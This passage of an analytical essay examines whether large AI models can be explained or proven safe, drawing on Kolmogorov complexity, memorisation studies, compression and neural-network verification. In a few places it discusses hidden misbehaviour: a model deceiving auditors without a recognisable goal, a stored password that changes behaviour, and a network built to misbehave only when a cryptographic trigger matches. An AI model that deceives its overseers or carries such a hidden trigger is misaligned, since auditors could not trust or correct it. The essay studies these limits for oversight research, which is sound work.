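This is correct. To cover all explanations at once, Rao then multiplies the bound for one explanation by the number of explanations with at most k bits, which is below $2^{k+1}$. This step uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. The product is tiny as long as k stays below about $0.18 \times 2^n$. When k is close to $2^n$, the product is about $2^{0.82 \times 2^n}$, which is far above 1 and therefore useless as an upper limit on a probability. For n = 20, the proof works up to about 189,000 bits, while $2^n$ is about a million.

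An established theory gives the right trade-off. Rate distortion theory studies how much error people have to accept when they store data in too few bits, and *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* applies it to single strings. One of its examples counts the positions at which two strings differ, which is exactly the error in Rao's theorem. The share of the table that one needs for an error rate δ of up to one half is about

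$$1 - H(\delta), \quad H(\delta) = -\delta \log_2 \delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

One can choose a limited set of tables so that every possible table is close to one of them, and then store only the number of the nearest one. If an error of 25% is allowed, the description is about 19% of the full length, so Rao's proof covers nearly the whole range in which the claim is true. An error of 20% requires 28% of the full length, compared with 60% for the simple method, and an error of 1% requires 92%.

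Short explanations of a random function are inaccurate, and accuracy rises steadily with length. But nobody could train a model to compute such a function without showing it the whole table, because the answers it has seen contain no information about the others. Learning works only where there are patterns, which a shorter description can also use. Rao suggests that complex systems may behave like random functions in certain regions of their inputs, which is possible, but the theorem is not evidence for it.

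### Adding performance to the bound

A large difference in complexity can also have almost no effect on how well a model performs. Suzuki and Wang prove this with a construction much like the password example. They start from a simple probability distribution over outputs and move a tiny amount of probability, $\delta$, to one output that takes a very long description. An exact description of the new distribution has to identify that output, so it can be arbitrarily long. But a model that keeps using the simple distribution has an average score that is worse by only an amount proportional to $\delta^2$.

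Suzuki and Wang therefore measure the complexity of the answers that a model has to give, instead of the complexity of the distribution they come from. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- **Complex environment:** the right outputs take long descriptions even for someone who knows the inputs.
- **Good performance:** the model gives the right outputs high probability.
- **Interpretable explanation:** people can understand the explanation.
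- **Complete faithfulness:** a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation, to any precision.

Giving up one condition makes the others easy to satisfy. In slides for a talk about the paper, Suzuki and Wang describe a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI". It has a short and exact explanation but is useless. A system that only repeats the user's words performs its task perfectly and is just as easy to explain, because the task is simple. For a good chatbot, the source code and weights together are a completely faithful explanation, but nobody can read it.

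Interpretability is hard to define, so the theorem uses a condition that any interpretable explanation has to meet, which is to be short. Let x be a question and y the right answer, and let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to y. Let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on x. Finally, let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x. Then

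$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell+1) \;\geq\; C(y \mid x) - c,$$

where c is a fixed number that does not depend on the model, the question or the answer. The first term is the model's log-loss on this answer, which is higher the less probable the model rated it. The same inequality holds for averages over any distribution of questions and answers.

The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer y. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every possible output and divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments of those lengths. Identifying the segment for y takes about $-\log_2 Q(y|x)$ bits, because longer segments need fewer digits. The explanation and these bits together determine y, so their combined length cannot be much less than C(y|x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

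Suppose that C(y|x) is 10,000 bits and the model's log-loss on y is 2,000 bits. The difference is 8,000 bits. After subtracting the logarithmic term, the explanation must be at least about 7,970 bits long, less the constant c.

### How much does one answer require?

An explanation of 7,970 bits is about 250 words of plain text, which a person can read in a minute. The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer y, because one program that prints y just contains y, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y.

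Suzuki and Wang support their claim about human limits with figures for reading and memory. People read about 238 words of English a minute, or roughly 4 billion bits in a year of nonstop reading. The record for memorising digits of π is 70,000, or at most 233,000 bits. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, take 28 billion bits even after rounding each weight to 4 bits, so nobody can read them. But by the same count, a 1,000-word answer has about 32,000 bits, and for a question with such an answer, the inequality allows an explanation that takes about four minutes to read.

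The limit is looser for models that produce images. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so the bound could in principle require about 17 hours of reading. The bound could be much higher if the explanation has to cover the model's internal activity. Suzuki and Wang's theorem also applies when the internal values are added to the output, and a model may compute millions of these for a single answer. Most people don't want an explanation that reproduces all of them, since it would be a record of the calculation.

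For good models, the bound is often weaker than the length of the answer suggests. If an answer is long because it contains unpredictable details, the model's log-loss is high too, and there may be little left for the explanation to supply. Suzuki and Wang respond with an extreme case in which there is only one question, and its only right answer is a fixed string that can't be compressed. A perfect model has a log-loss of zero, so the explanation has to supply all the complexity of the string. They correctly conclude that the gap between log-loss and complexity can be arbitrarily large, but in their example the gap grows only because the answer does, and the explanation is just an instruction to print the string.

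They add that a global explanation, which covers every question, must be at least as long as the explanation for any single question, up to a constant. On its own, this lower bound is still no greater than the length of the longest answer.

### A bound for many answers together

The same proof yields a much stronger result, which Suzuki and Wang do not state. Take N questions $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ with right answers $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, and let ℓ now be the length of one explanation that covers the model's behaviour on all questions. Anyone who has it can calculate the probability of any *list* of answers by multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers. One pointer then picks out the right list. Its length is about the sum of the log-losses, so

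$$\ell + 2\log_2(\ell+1) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 Q(y_i \mid x_i) \;\geq\; C(y_1,\ldots,y_N \mid x_1,\ldots,x_N) - c'.$$

Here c' is another fixed number. The explanation appears only once in the inequality, while the complexity on the right can keep growing as the list gets longer.

Suppose a company gives a million products random 15-digit serial numbers, and a model has learned them all. Each number holds about 50 bits, and none helps to predict another, so the list's complexity is about 50 million bits. If the model's log-loss averages 2 bits per number, its total loss is 2 million bits. A completely faithful explanation then has at least about 48 million bits, which would take more than 100 hours to read without a break. With a billion products, it would take about 12 years. The original inequality, applied to one product at a time, gives a lower bound of at most about 50 bits.

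More questions do not always mean more complexity. For example, a program of a few lines can print the answers to a billion multiplication problems. The joint bound forces an explanation to be long only if the model has learned many things that do not follow from one another. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this knowledge real models contain. The bound supports the argument's first two premises for a model that has memorised many unrelated facts.

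### Can anyone prove that a particular model is complex?

Suzuki and Wang admit that nobody can expect to calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. If someone wrote a short program that handled language well, that complexity would be low, and their theorem would be no obstacle. They consider such a program unlikely, because text generation was poor until large language models arrived, but they call this view a hypothesis that only further experience with AI can support.

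A deeper difficulty comes from a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) highlights. For any system of axioms and rules of proof, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any string x, even though this is true of nearly all strings. If such proofs existed for some very large L, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that shows some string to have complexity above L, and print that string. The program would need only enough bits to hold L and the search instructions, which is far fewer than L. The string would then have a description shorter than L, which contradicts the proof.

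Finzi and colleagues estimate that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, about a paragraph of text. Nobody should therefore expect a proof that a particular frontier model has no complete description a few pages long, even if it seems obvious that none exists. Critics of interpretability can still argue from probability. In the serial-number example, coin tosses produced the facts, so a short description is possible but overwhelmingly unlikely. For facts about the real world, critics have to argue from failed attempts to find a short description.

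*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows, without relying on random facts, that powerful general methods of prediction must be very complex. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the predictor and always print the opposite bit, producing a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. This second program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that eventually learns to predict every sequence with a description of n bits or fewer must take nearly n bits or more to describe.

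Like Rao's theorem, this result concerns the worst case, in which a predictor has to cope with sequences constructed to defeat it. A language model only has to do well on text that people write. Legg also finds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any system of axioms can prove, restricts the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity.

### The training recipe as an explanation

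Kolmogorov complexity also has a weakness as a measure of explanations, because it ignores how long a program takes to run. The training code, training data and random seed determine a model's weights, provided that the computer rounds numbers the same way and performs operations in the same order. (The seed is a number from which software generates the apparently random choices in training.) A program can therefore describe the model exactly by training it again and then running it on the input. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, this program is a completely faithful explanation.

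For a language model, the recipe is long because it includes the data. But some systems need no data from people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, while the finished network plays better than any human and its weights take megabytes. If the rules, the code and the seed fit in 100 kilobytes, then K(f) is at most about 800,000 bits, whatever the size of the network.

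So a short description can match a capable model on every input, and the recipe meets the length limit in the critics' argument. But it doesn't tell a reader why the model gives up its queen in a certain position, or whether the model plays some rare endgame badly. The recipe explains where the model came from but gives a reader nothing to check. To learn more from it, a reader would have to repeat thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips and then study the resulting weights.

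A model trained on a large amount of data can have a shorter exact description than the amount of data suggests. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a way to compress a model by encoding a training run on artificial data. One network, the teacher, generates examples, and another, the student, learns from them. The receiver has an identical copy of the student at every step, so each example takes only enough bits to correct the student's predictions towards the teacher's, and almost none once the two agree. Together, these bits describe the finished student exactly, though not the teacher.

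The length of this code depends neither on the number of weights nor on how unpredictable the data are. *Requential Coding* reports much smaller sizes than earlier methods, and the gap grows with model size. This further weakens the argument from file size. The method is currently useful mainly for measuring compressed size, because the time needed to produce the code grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. Its output is again a set of training instructions, not an explanation a person could follow.

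A time limit would exclude such recipes, because retraining a network for every answer would exceed any reasonable limit. Rao's three-line proof still works if K(f) and K(g) count only programs that answer within a fixed number of steps. Finzi and colleagues use a similar idea to define *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. Among all programs that run within the time limit, they choose the one that minimises its length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions. The epiplexity is the length of that program.

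Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that rules with equally short descriptions can give a model very different amounts of structure to learn. These automata are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so each takes 8 bits to specify. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the results from random data. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high, meaning that there was a lot of structure to learn.

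This fits the intuition that AlphaZero's network contains much more than the rules of chess. But it is hard to prove that fast descriptions must be long. Finzi and colleagues assume, as modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Under that assumption, they show that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, so doubling the data adds only a constant to the guaranteed minimum. They acknowledge that this growth is far slower than what they see with some natural data, so the case that capable models need long descriptions rests on measurements of real models and data.

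## Where does the length come from, and can knowledge be separated from aims?

According to the joint inequality, an explanation has to be long if the model has learned many facts that do not follow from one another. Researchers have estimated how much information a language model can hold by training models on invented data whose information content they know exactly.

### How many bits does a parameter hold?

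A model may predict an ordinary sentence well because it has stored the sentence or because it has learned English, so ordinary text is unsuitable for this measurement. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), drawn from a set of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. No string helps to predict another, so if a trained model's predictions allow a string to be encoded in 104 bits, the model must have stored the other 600.

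Morris and colleagues added up the bits of data that models memorised, and enlarged the training set until the total stopped rising. This happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a file of weights hold no memorised data.

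In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies in plain English. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

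Newer measurements give similar or lower figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts without error. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of small models.

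### From bits to years of reading

At 238 words a minute and about 32 bits a word, someone who reads for 2,000 hours a year gets through about 0.9 billion bits. For a model with a trillion parameters, the measurements imply these reading times:

| Training data | Bits per parameter | Working years of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3,900 |
| Random facts, learned without error | 2.0–2.2 | 2,200–2,400 |
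| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2,200 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1,100 |
| Random data, another model family | 0.78 | 860 |

Some models are larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of commercial models from how many obscure facts they can reproduce. It puts GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a likely range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. At 2 bits each, 4.7 trillion parameters come to about 10,000 working years.

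If each part made sense without the rest, a thousand people could read 2 trillion bits in a little over two years, which a government or a large company could afford. But a readable text would be much longer, because nobody writes as compactly as a compressed file. The facts in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies carry about 47 bits, while their sample biography has 54 words, or more than 1,700 bits of plain text. At that ratio, a text containing 2 trillion bits of facts would take about 80,000 working years to read. A bare list of the names, dates and places would still take about 15,000 working years.

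All these figures assume that a large model can store as much per parameter as a tiny one and that training has used all of that capacity. A model trained on ordinary text may store much less.

### How much of a model is redundant?

Engineers shrink models to run them more cheaply. They can round the weights to fewer bits (quantisation), delete some of them (pruning) or train a smaller model to imitate the original (distillation). *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares these methods on several models, including Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions LLaMA answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

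| Version of LLaMA-3.1-8B | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 76.8 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 61.4 | 71.6 |
| Half the weights deleted (Wanda) | 40.6 | 19.5 |
| Narrower layers, then distillation | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| Half the layers removed, then distillation | 60.9 | 30.0 |

Gentler pruning can do better. *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog* (2026) describes a method that alternates small cuts with light retraining. The method reduced three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to about 60% of their size with no loss in mathematical reasoning.

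Quantisation can go below 4 bits per weight. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (*All for 1-Bit*, 2026) store a model's main weights at one bit each, which saves over 90% of the memory, and report better accuracy than earlier methods of this kind. Those methods are a modest standard, since one of them cut LLaMA-3-8B's average score from 72.5% to 55.4% even with 3.25 bits per weight.

These methods start from the finished weights, so they can't measure how much of the capacity training has used. *Requential Coding* instead counts the bits a model takes in during training. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common recipe, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and this figure falls as models grow. Among models that predict text equally well, the larger ones have shorter codes in total, although they have up to about a hundred times as many parameters.

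Even so, this redundancy is far too small to allow a short explanation. A person can read about 3.7 million bits in an eight-hour day. A trillion 16-bit weights would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 4 million to fit that limit, and a code of 1 bit per parameter compresses them only by a factor of 16. A better method might find a much shorter description, but current measurements support the premise that capable language models contain a great deal of detail.

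Average scores also don't show everything the shrunken models lose. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), for example, describes heavily quantised small models that still write rare words they can no longer define.

### Are readable rules too weak?

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) uses a proof by contradiction to argue that readable rules can't capture what makes language models useful.

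1. Suppose that someone could explain a language model fully.
2. The explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a program of if-then rules that engineers write after interviewing specialists.
4. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
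5. So the rules cannot cover everything that the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules leave out.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. Step 3 is true only if the term covers every possible program made of readable rules, but the historical record in step 4 covers only the programs that people wrote. Those programs were weak because engineers could include only what specialists could put into words, and had to write every rule by hand. Rules extracted from a trained model would not have these limits.

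At least one set of rules is strong enough to do exactly what a language model does. The model works by multiplying and adding numbers, and someone could write each operation as a rule, such as "multiply the third number by 0.27 and add the result to the total". Cheng could correctly reply that nobody can read trillions of such rules, but that makes length the obstacle, and the failure of expert systems is weak evidence of how long a successful set of rules must be.

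Cheng argues that rules fail because language is discrete while models are continuous, so a translation always loses something. But a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the model it runs is discrete too. The conclusion about value is also too strong, because a set of rules that can't do everything the model can may still capture much of what is valuable.

Cheng's discussion of skill is more convincing. It uses the example of Cook Ding, an extraordinarily skilled butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. Cheng points out that the best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the wear on the blade, the gap between the bones and much else, and each changes the effect of the others. Cheng grants that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, but thinks nobody could write it in practice. Language models may have a lot of knowledge like this, which is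 neither a list of facts nor a short procedure.

### Facts as a database

An auditor may not need to read everything a model has stored. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, argued this in a September 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Segerie had suggested that a chess program might memorise how to play certain endgames, as strong human players do, and that this knowledge might have no short description. Bushnaq agreed that chess programs and language models contain memorised knowledge, but thought it was relatively easy to understand, because "that's just a database". In his view, the difficult part is the algorithm that determines when to look something up and what to do with it.

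If a model's knowledge can be separated from the parts that use it, the explanation could be far shorter. An auditor who knows that one part only supplies the capitals of countries can check the part that uses them without reading the list. An explanation could also refer to an existing encyclopedia and list only the entries where the model differs.

Bushnaq expects the algorithms to have short descriptions because models work well on inputs they have never seen. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters. A polynomial of degree 175 billion, fitted to the same text, would be little more than a lookup table and would do terribly on anything new. GPT-3 does well on new text, so Bushnaq concludes that it must have learned something much simpler than its parameter count suggests. This is possible because many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function.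 Under singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that accounts for this, such networks have a much smaller effective number of parameters. Bushnaq admits that expecting the simpler description to look like an algorithm takes a further "leap of faith."

For today's language models, this argument does not show that a description shorter than the weights exists. A model that generalises should have a description shorter than its training data, but the weights may already be that description. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters (about 32 gigabytes) that learned from about 7 terabytes of text, so its weights are over 200 times smaller than its data.

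Segerie objected that people might be unable to understand even a short description. A commenter on the transcript added that reducing a trillion parameters to an effective 100 million would still leave far too much for people to comprehend. Segerie also doubted that anyone could define everyday concepts exactly, since a definition such as "a human is a featherless biped" always has counterexamples. Knowledge of such concepts may account for much of the length of a model's description, and it would not fit neatly into a database.

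### Do facts and procedures come apart in real models?

Some evidence for a split between facts and procedures comes from how models have improved over time. Li asked models 1,400 questions about facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the year in which an obscure institution opened. Even someone who can guess the rough period needs about 9 more bits to identify such a year. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points, but newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. Earlier work found, however, that capability per parameter on reasoning benchmarks doubles about every 3.5 months. Li concludes that developers can compress procedures but not facts.

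If this is right, small models give a rough idea of how long the procedures can be. Li reports that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters does as well on standard benchmarks as a 2023 model with 70 billion. At 2 bits per parameter, one person would need about 15 working years to read everything in the smaller model, which a team could manage. But Li's division of the parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language is only theoretical. The experiment shows that two kinds of score change at different rates, and does not locate the shares inside any model.

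Shrinking a model also affects the two kinds of score differently. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 99% of its MMLU score but only 39% of its GSM8K score after losing half its layers. This does not fit well with Li's picture, in which procedures are the small and compressible part of a model, because removing layers harmed procedures more than facts.

However, the tests exaggerate this contrast. A calculation with eight steps, each of which the model gets right 90% of the time, gives the right answer only 43% of the time, so slight damage to each step greatly lowers the final accuracy. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. After Wanda pruning, the model kept 66% of its MMLU score but only 43% of its lead over guessing. Most MMLU questions are also about things that many texts mention, and obscure facts may be less robust.

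Basareh and colleagues' largest experiment shows what a clean split might look like. About 99% of the model's parameters form a table with one row for each of 16,640 entities, and only 4,617 parameters process its contents. But each row has just 19 numbers. All the entities share the same 19 positions, so no position belongs to a single fact.

Larger models share their neurons in a similar way. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. If a model represents each feature as a direction, one layer can hold far more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with each other slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Each neuron then takes part in many features, so an auditor cannot simply sort the neurons into facts and procedures.

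Bushnaq compares looking for the meaning of single neurons to asking which transistor in a laptop belongs to the web browser. The browser is a separate program, but this is clear only in the code. Bushnaq hopes to find a similar mapping from a network's weights to a more orderly description, so superposition does not rule out separating knowledge from aims in that description, though someone has to find the mapping first.

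Facts also have no fixed place among a model's components. MLP layers, which process each token separately, seem to be better at storing facts, but attention layers, which move information between tokens, can store them too. Many researchers regard MLP layers as the main store, and some have changed individual facts by editing these layers. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without any MLP layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged, and found that those on MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as those of the same size on attention layers.

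### How long is a description of a model's aims?

The part that sets a model's aims could be very short. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour late in training, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most about one bit of information. A million such scores would supply at most about a million bits, which a person could read in a little over two hours.

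Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stores relatively little information about individual examples. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with reinforcement learning and with supervised training, which shows the model the right answers. At equal accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the examples. In another test, they hid two-digit secrets in the answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the secret bits, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever produced the secrets by chance, so it earned no reward for them.

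But a short change can rely on a great deal that was already there. "Help the user" is only three words, but its effect depends on what the model has learned about people and help. Those million bits would describe the difference between the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they would mean little to someone who didn't understand the earlier model. That model may also have already acquired aims from its training text.

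Bushnaq acknowledged in the debate that nobody knows what form an aim takes inside a model, and did not expect to find a separate component for lying. Segerie thought it fairly plausible that models have no single clear goal, and that a model could deceive people without any goal that an auditor would recognise as deception.

Good aims alone would not make a model safe, either. A model with good aims can still poison someone if its database lists a toxic mushroom as edible. A stored entry can also work as an instruction, such as a password that changes the model's behavior. An auditor could safely skip the database only after showing that no entry can lead to a harmful action, which is hard to show for an AI agent that acts on its stored knowledge.

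## Must a certificate describe the whole model, and how long can it be?

An auditor can skip a model's stored facts only with an argument that holds whatever those facts are. For some properties, such an argument is easy to find. Suppose a program answers questions from a table with a trillion entries, too many for anyone to read. Before printing an answer, the program checks whether the answer contains "7391", the code to a safe, and if so, prints "No answer" instead. The program therefore never prints the code, whatever the table contains.

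The proof that this program never prints 7391 has two cases. If the answer in the table doesn't contain 7391, the program prints that answer unchanged, so the output doesn't contain 7391 either. If the answer does contain 7391, the program prints "No answer", which doesn't contain it. The proof does not depend on any entry in the table, so a table a thousand times larger would not make the proof longer.

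A completely faithful explanation identifies one function out of all possible functions, so here it would have to include the table, unless the entries followed some pattern. A certificate only has to show that the function meets the specification. The critics assume that a certificate must contain a completely faithful explanation, and the example shows that this is not true in general. It is close to true for some other properties, such as the correctness of every birth date in the table, which can only be proved by checking each date.

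### What would a filter for harm have to know?

The filter for 7391 is weak because the table could still contain "seven three nine one" or the same digits backwards. To block every way of revealing the code, the filter would have to interpret language. The specification "never gives a harmful answer" requires much more. Whether "take two more tablets" is harmful depends on the drug, the dose the patient has already taken and how well their kidneys work. Judging such cases correctly requires a lot of medical knowledge, and covering every kind of harm would require similar knowledge of many other subjects. The specification could end up containing as much knowledge of the world as the model, and it would then be no easier for people to read.

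A specification can avoid defining harm exactly by allowing only a subset of the harmless outputs. For example, a chess program whose last step allows only legal moves cannot give bad medical advice. This works for narrow tasks, but for a general assistant, the sets that are easy to define and certainly harmless, such as a single polite refusal, are too small to be useful.

Developers can also train a second network to act as the filter and try to prove a property of that network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems called safeNLP that takes this approach. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights sorts these lists into two classes. In one version, the network has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking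 to a machine. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, take the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use a tool to try to prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the right class.

Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but it does not show that the next rewording will fall inside the box, or that every sentence inside the box means the same thing. The connection between the numbers and their meaning depends on the language model, which the proof does not cover.

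### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that problems of this kind defeat the most ambitious plans for provably safe AI, including those of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. Proofs are about mathematical objects, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the mathematical model of the world behind it. Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs would not cause the landing software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cited attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

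Harm to people is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argued that predicting precisely whether an unknown virus is dangerous would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For a chatbot, the modeller would not even know what to simulate, because the same answer could end up in a private email or a political speech. It is also unclear what counts as misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

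Omohundro accepted most of these points but not the conclusion. Physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. Some engineers are translating these models into the languages of proof software. Most importantly, engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. When asked whether this meant proving that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower aim: the infrastructure people depend on should be provably secure against a specified class of attackers, with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys. People could also accept proof-carrying designs from an AI system they do not trust.

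This is a good answer for properties that people can state exactly. Another example of a short filter is a DNA synthesiser that rejects any order on a list of known pathogens. A proof about this filter would be valuable, but it would not show that the machine never makes anything harmful, because the list might be incomplete. A commenter in the same discussion argued that proving a program resists attack is feasible, because the proof is about the program's own behaviour. Proving that it never damages anything else, the commenter said, would require a description of everything it could damage, including an old database server with an undiscovered bug that a series of innocent requests happens to trigger.

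Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI has reached that level, but the objection remains, because Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs and saw the main difficulty in the models and specifications that have to come before the proofs.

### Hiding a formula in a network

Even when anyone can understand the specification, the proof may be extremely long. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed why by turning logical formulas into networks of ReLUs, a common kind of unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

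Take a formula whose variables are either true (1) or false (0), such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. A slight variant of the construction turns a formula with n clauses into a network in three steps.

1. Replace each "not a" with 1 − a.
2. For each clause, add up its three entries $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ and compute $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$. The result is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is.
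3. Add up the results for all clauses and output $\max(0,\, y_1 + \dots + y_n - (n-1))$.

The output is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, setting a and b to 1 and c to 0 makes the first clause true and the second false, so the output is max(0, 1 − 1) = 0. Changing c to 1 makes both clauses true, so the output is 1. The network needs only about one unit per clause. Proving that the network never outputs 1 requires proving that no assignment satisfies the formula.

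If the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the network needs an extra check, because setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause count as true. The check in Katz and colleagues' proof does not exclude this. For a small number ε, it requires

$$\max(0,\, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

to lie between 0 and ε, but this holds for every x from 0 to 1. The repair is to require the expression to equal ε, which happens only at 0 and 1, so the theorem survives. Language models do not raise this problem, since their inputs are tokens from a fixed list.

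Networks can contain more than logical formulas. *Hard to Explain* (2024) notes that any Boolean circuit, the standard mathematical description of digital electronics, can be efficiently turned into an ordinary network. Someone could therefore build a network that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function and misbehaves only if the result matches a stored value. A proof that the network is safe would have to show that no input produces that value.

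### Why some proofs have to be long

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time limited by a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Can this network output 1?" is in NP because a computer can confirm a "yes" by running the network once on an input that produces 1. Katz and colleagues proved that questions of this kind are NP-complete, meaning that a computer can quickly translate every other question in NP into one of them.

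The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this network stay below 1 on every input?" is in coNP, because a single input on which the network reaches 1 or more proves that the answer is no. Since this question is the reverse of an NP-complete one, every question in coNP translates into it.

A safety auditor wants evidence that a network is safe, meaning that it never outputs 1. Suppose every safe network had a proof of its safety that a computer could check quickly. The safety question would then be in NP, and so would every other problem in coNP, because each of them translates into the safety question. The two classes would therefore be identical (NP = coNP). Most computer scientists believe that they differ. If they do, then for any method of proof that a computer can check quickly, there are networks whose safety proofs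 grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

This limit also applies to certificates that begin with a readable explanation of the network, because the explanation counts towards the length. It applies even to networks with a very short complete description. The Pythagorean triples problem takes one sentence to state, and each of its clauses has three entries, so it fits the construction above. The resulting network would be tiny by modern standards, but Heule, Kullmann and Marek's proof that it never outputs 1 is almost 200 terabytes long.

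### Finding the part of a network that matters

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually study one behaviour at a time and look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces that behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard this search can get. Among other questions, they ask whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output with all other neurons removed.

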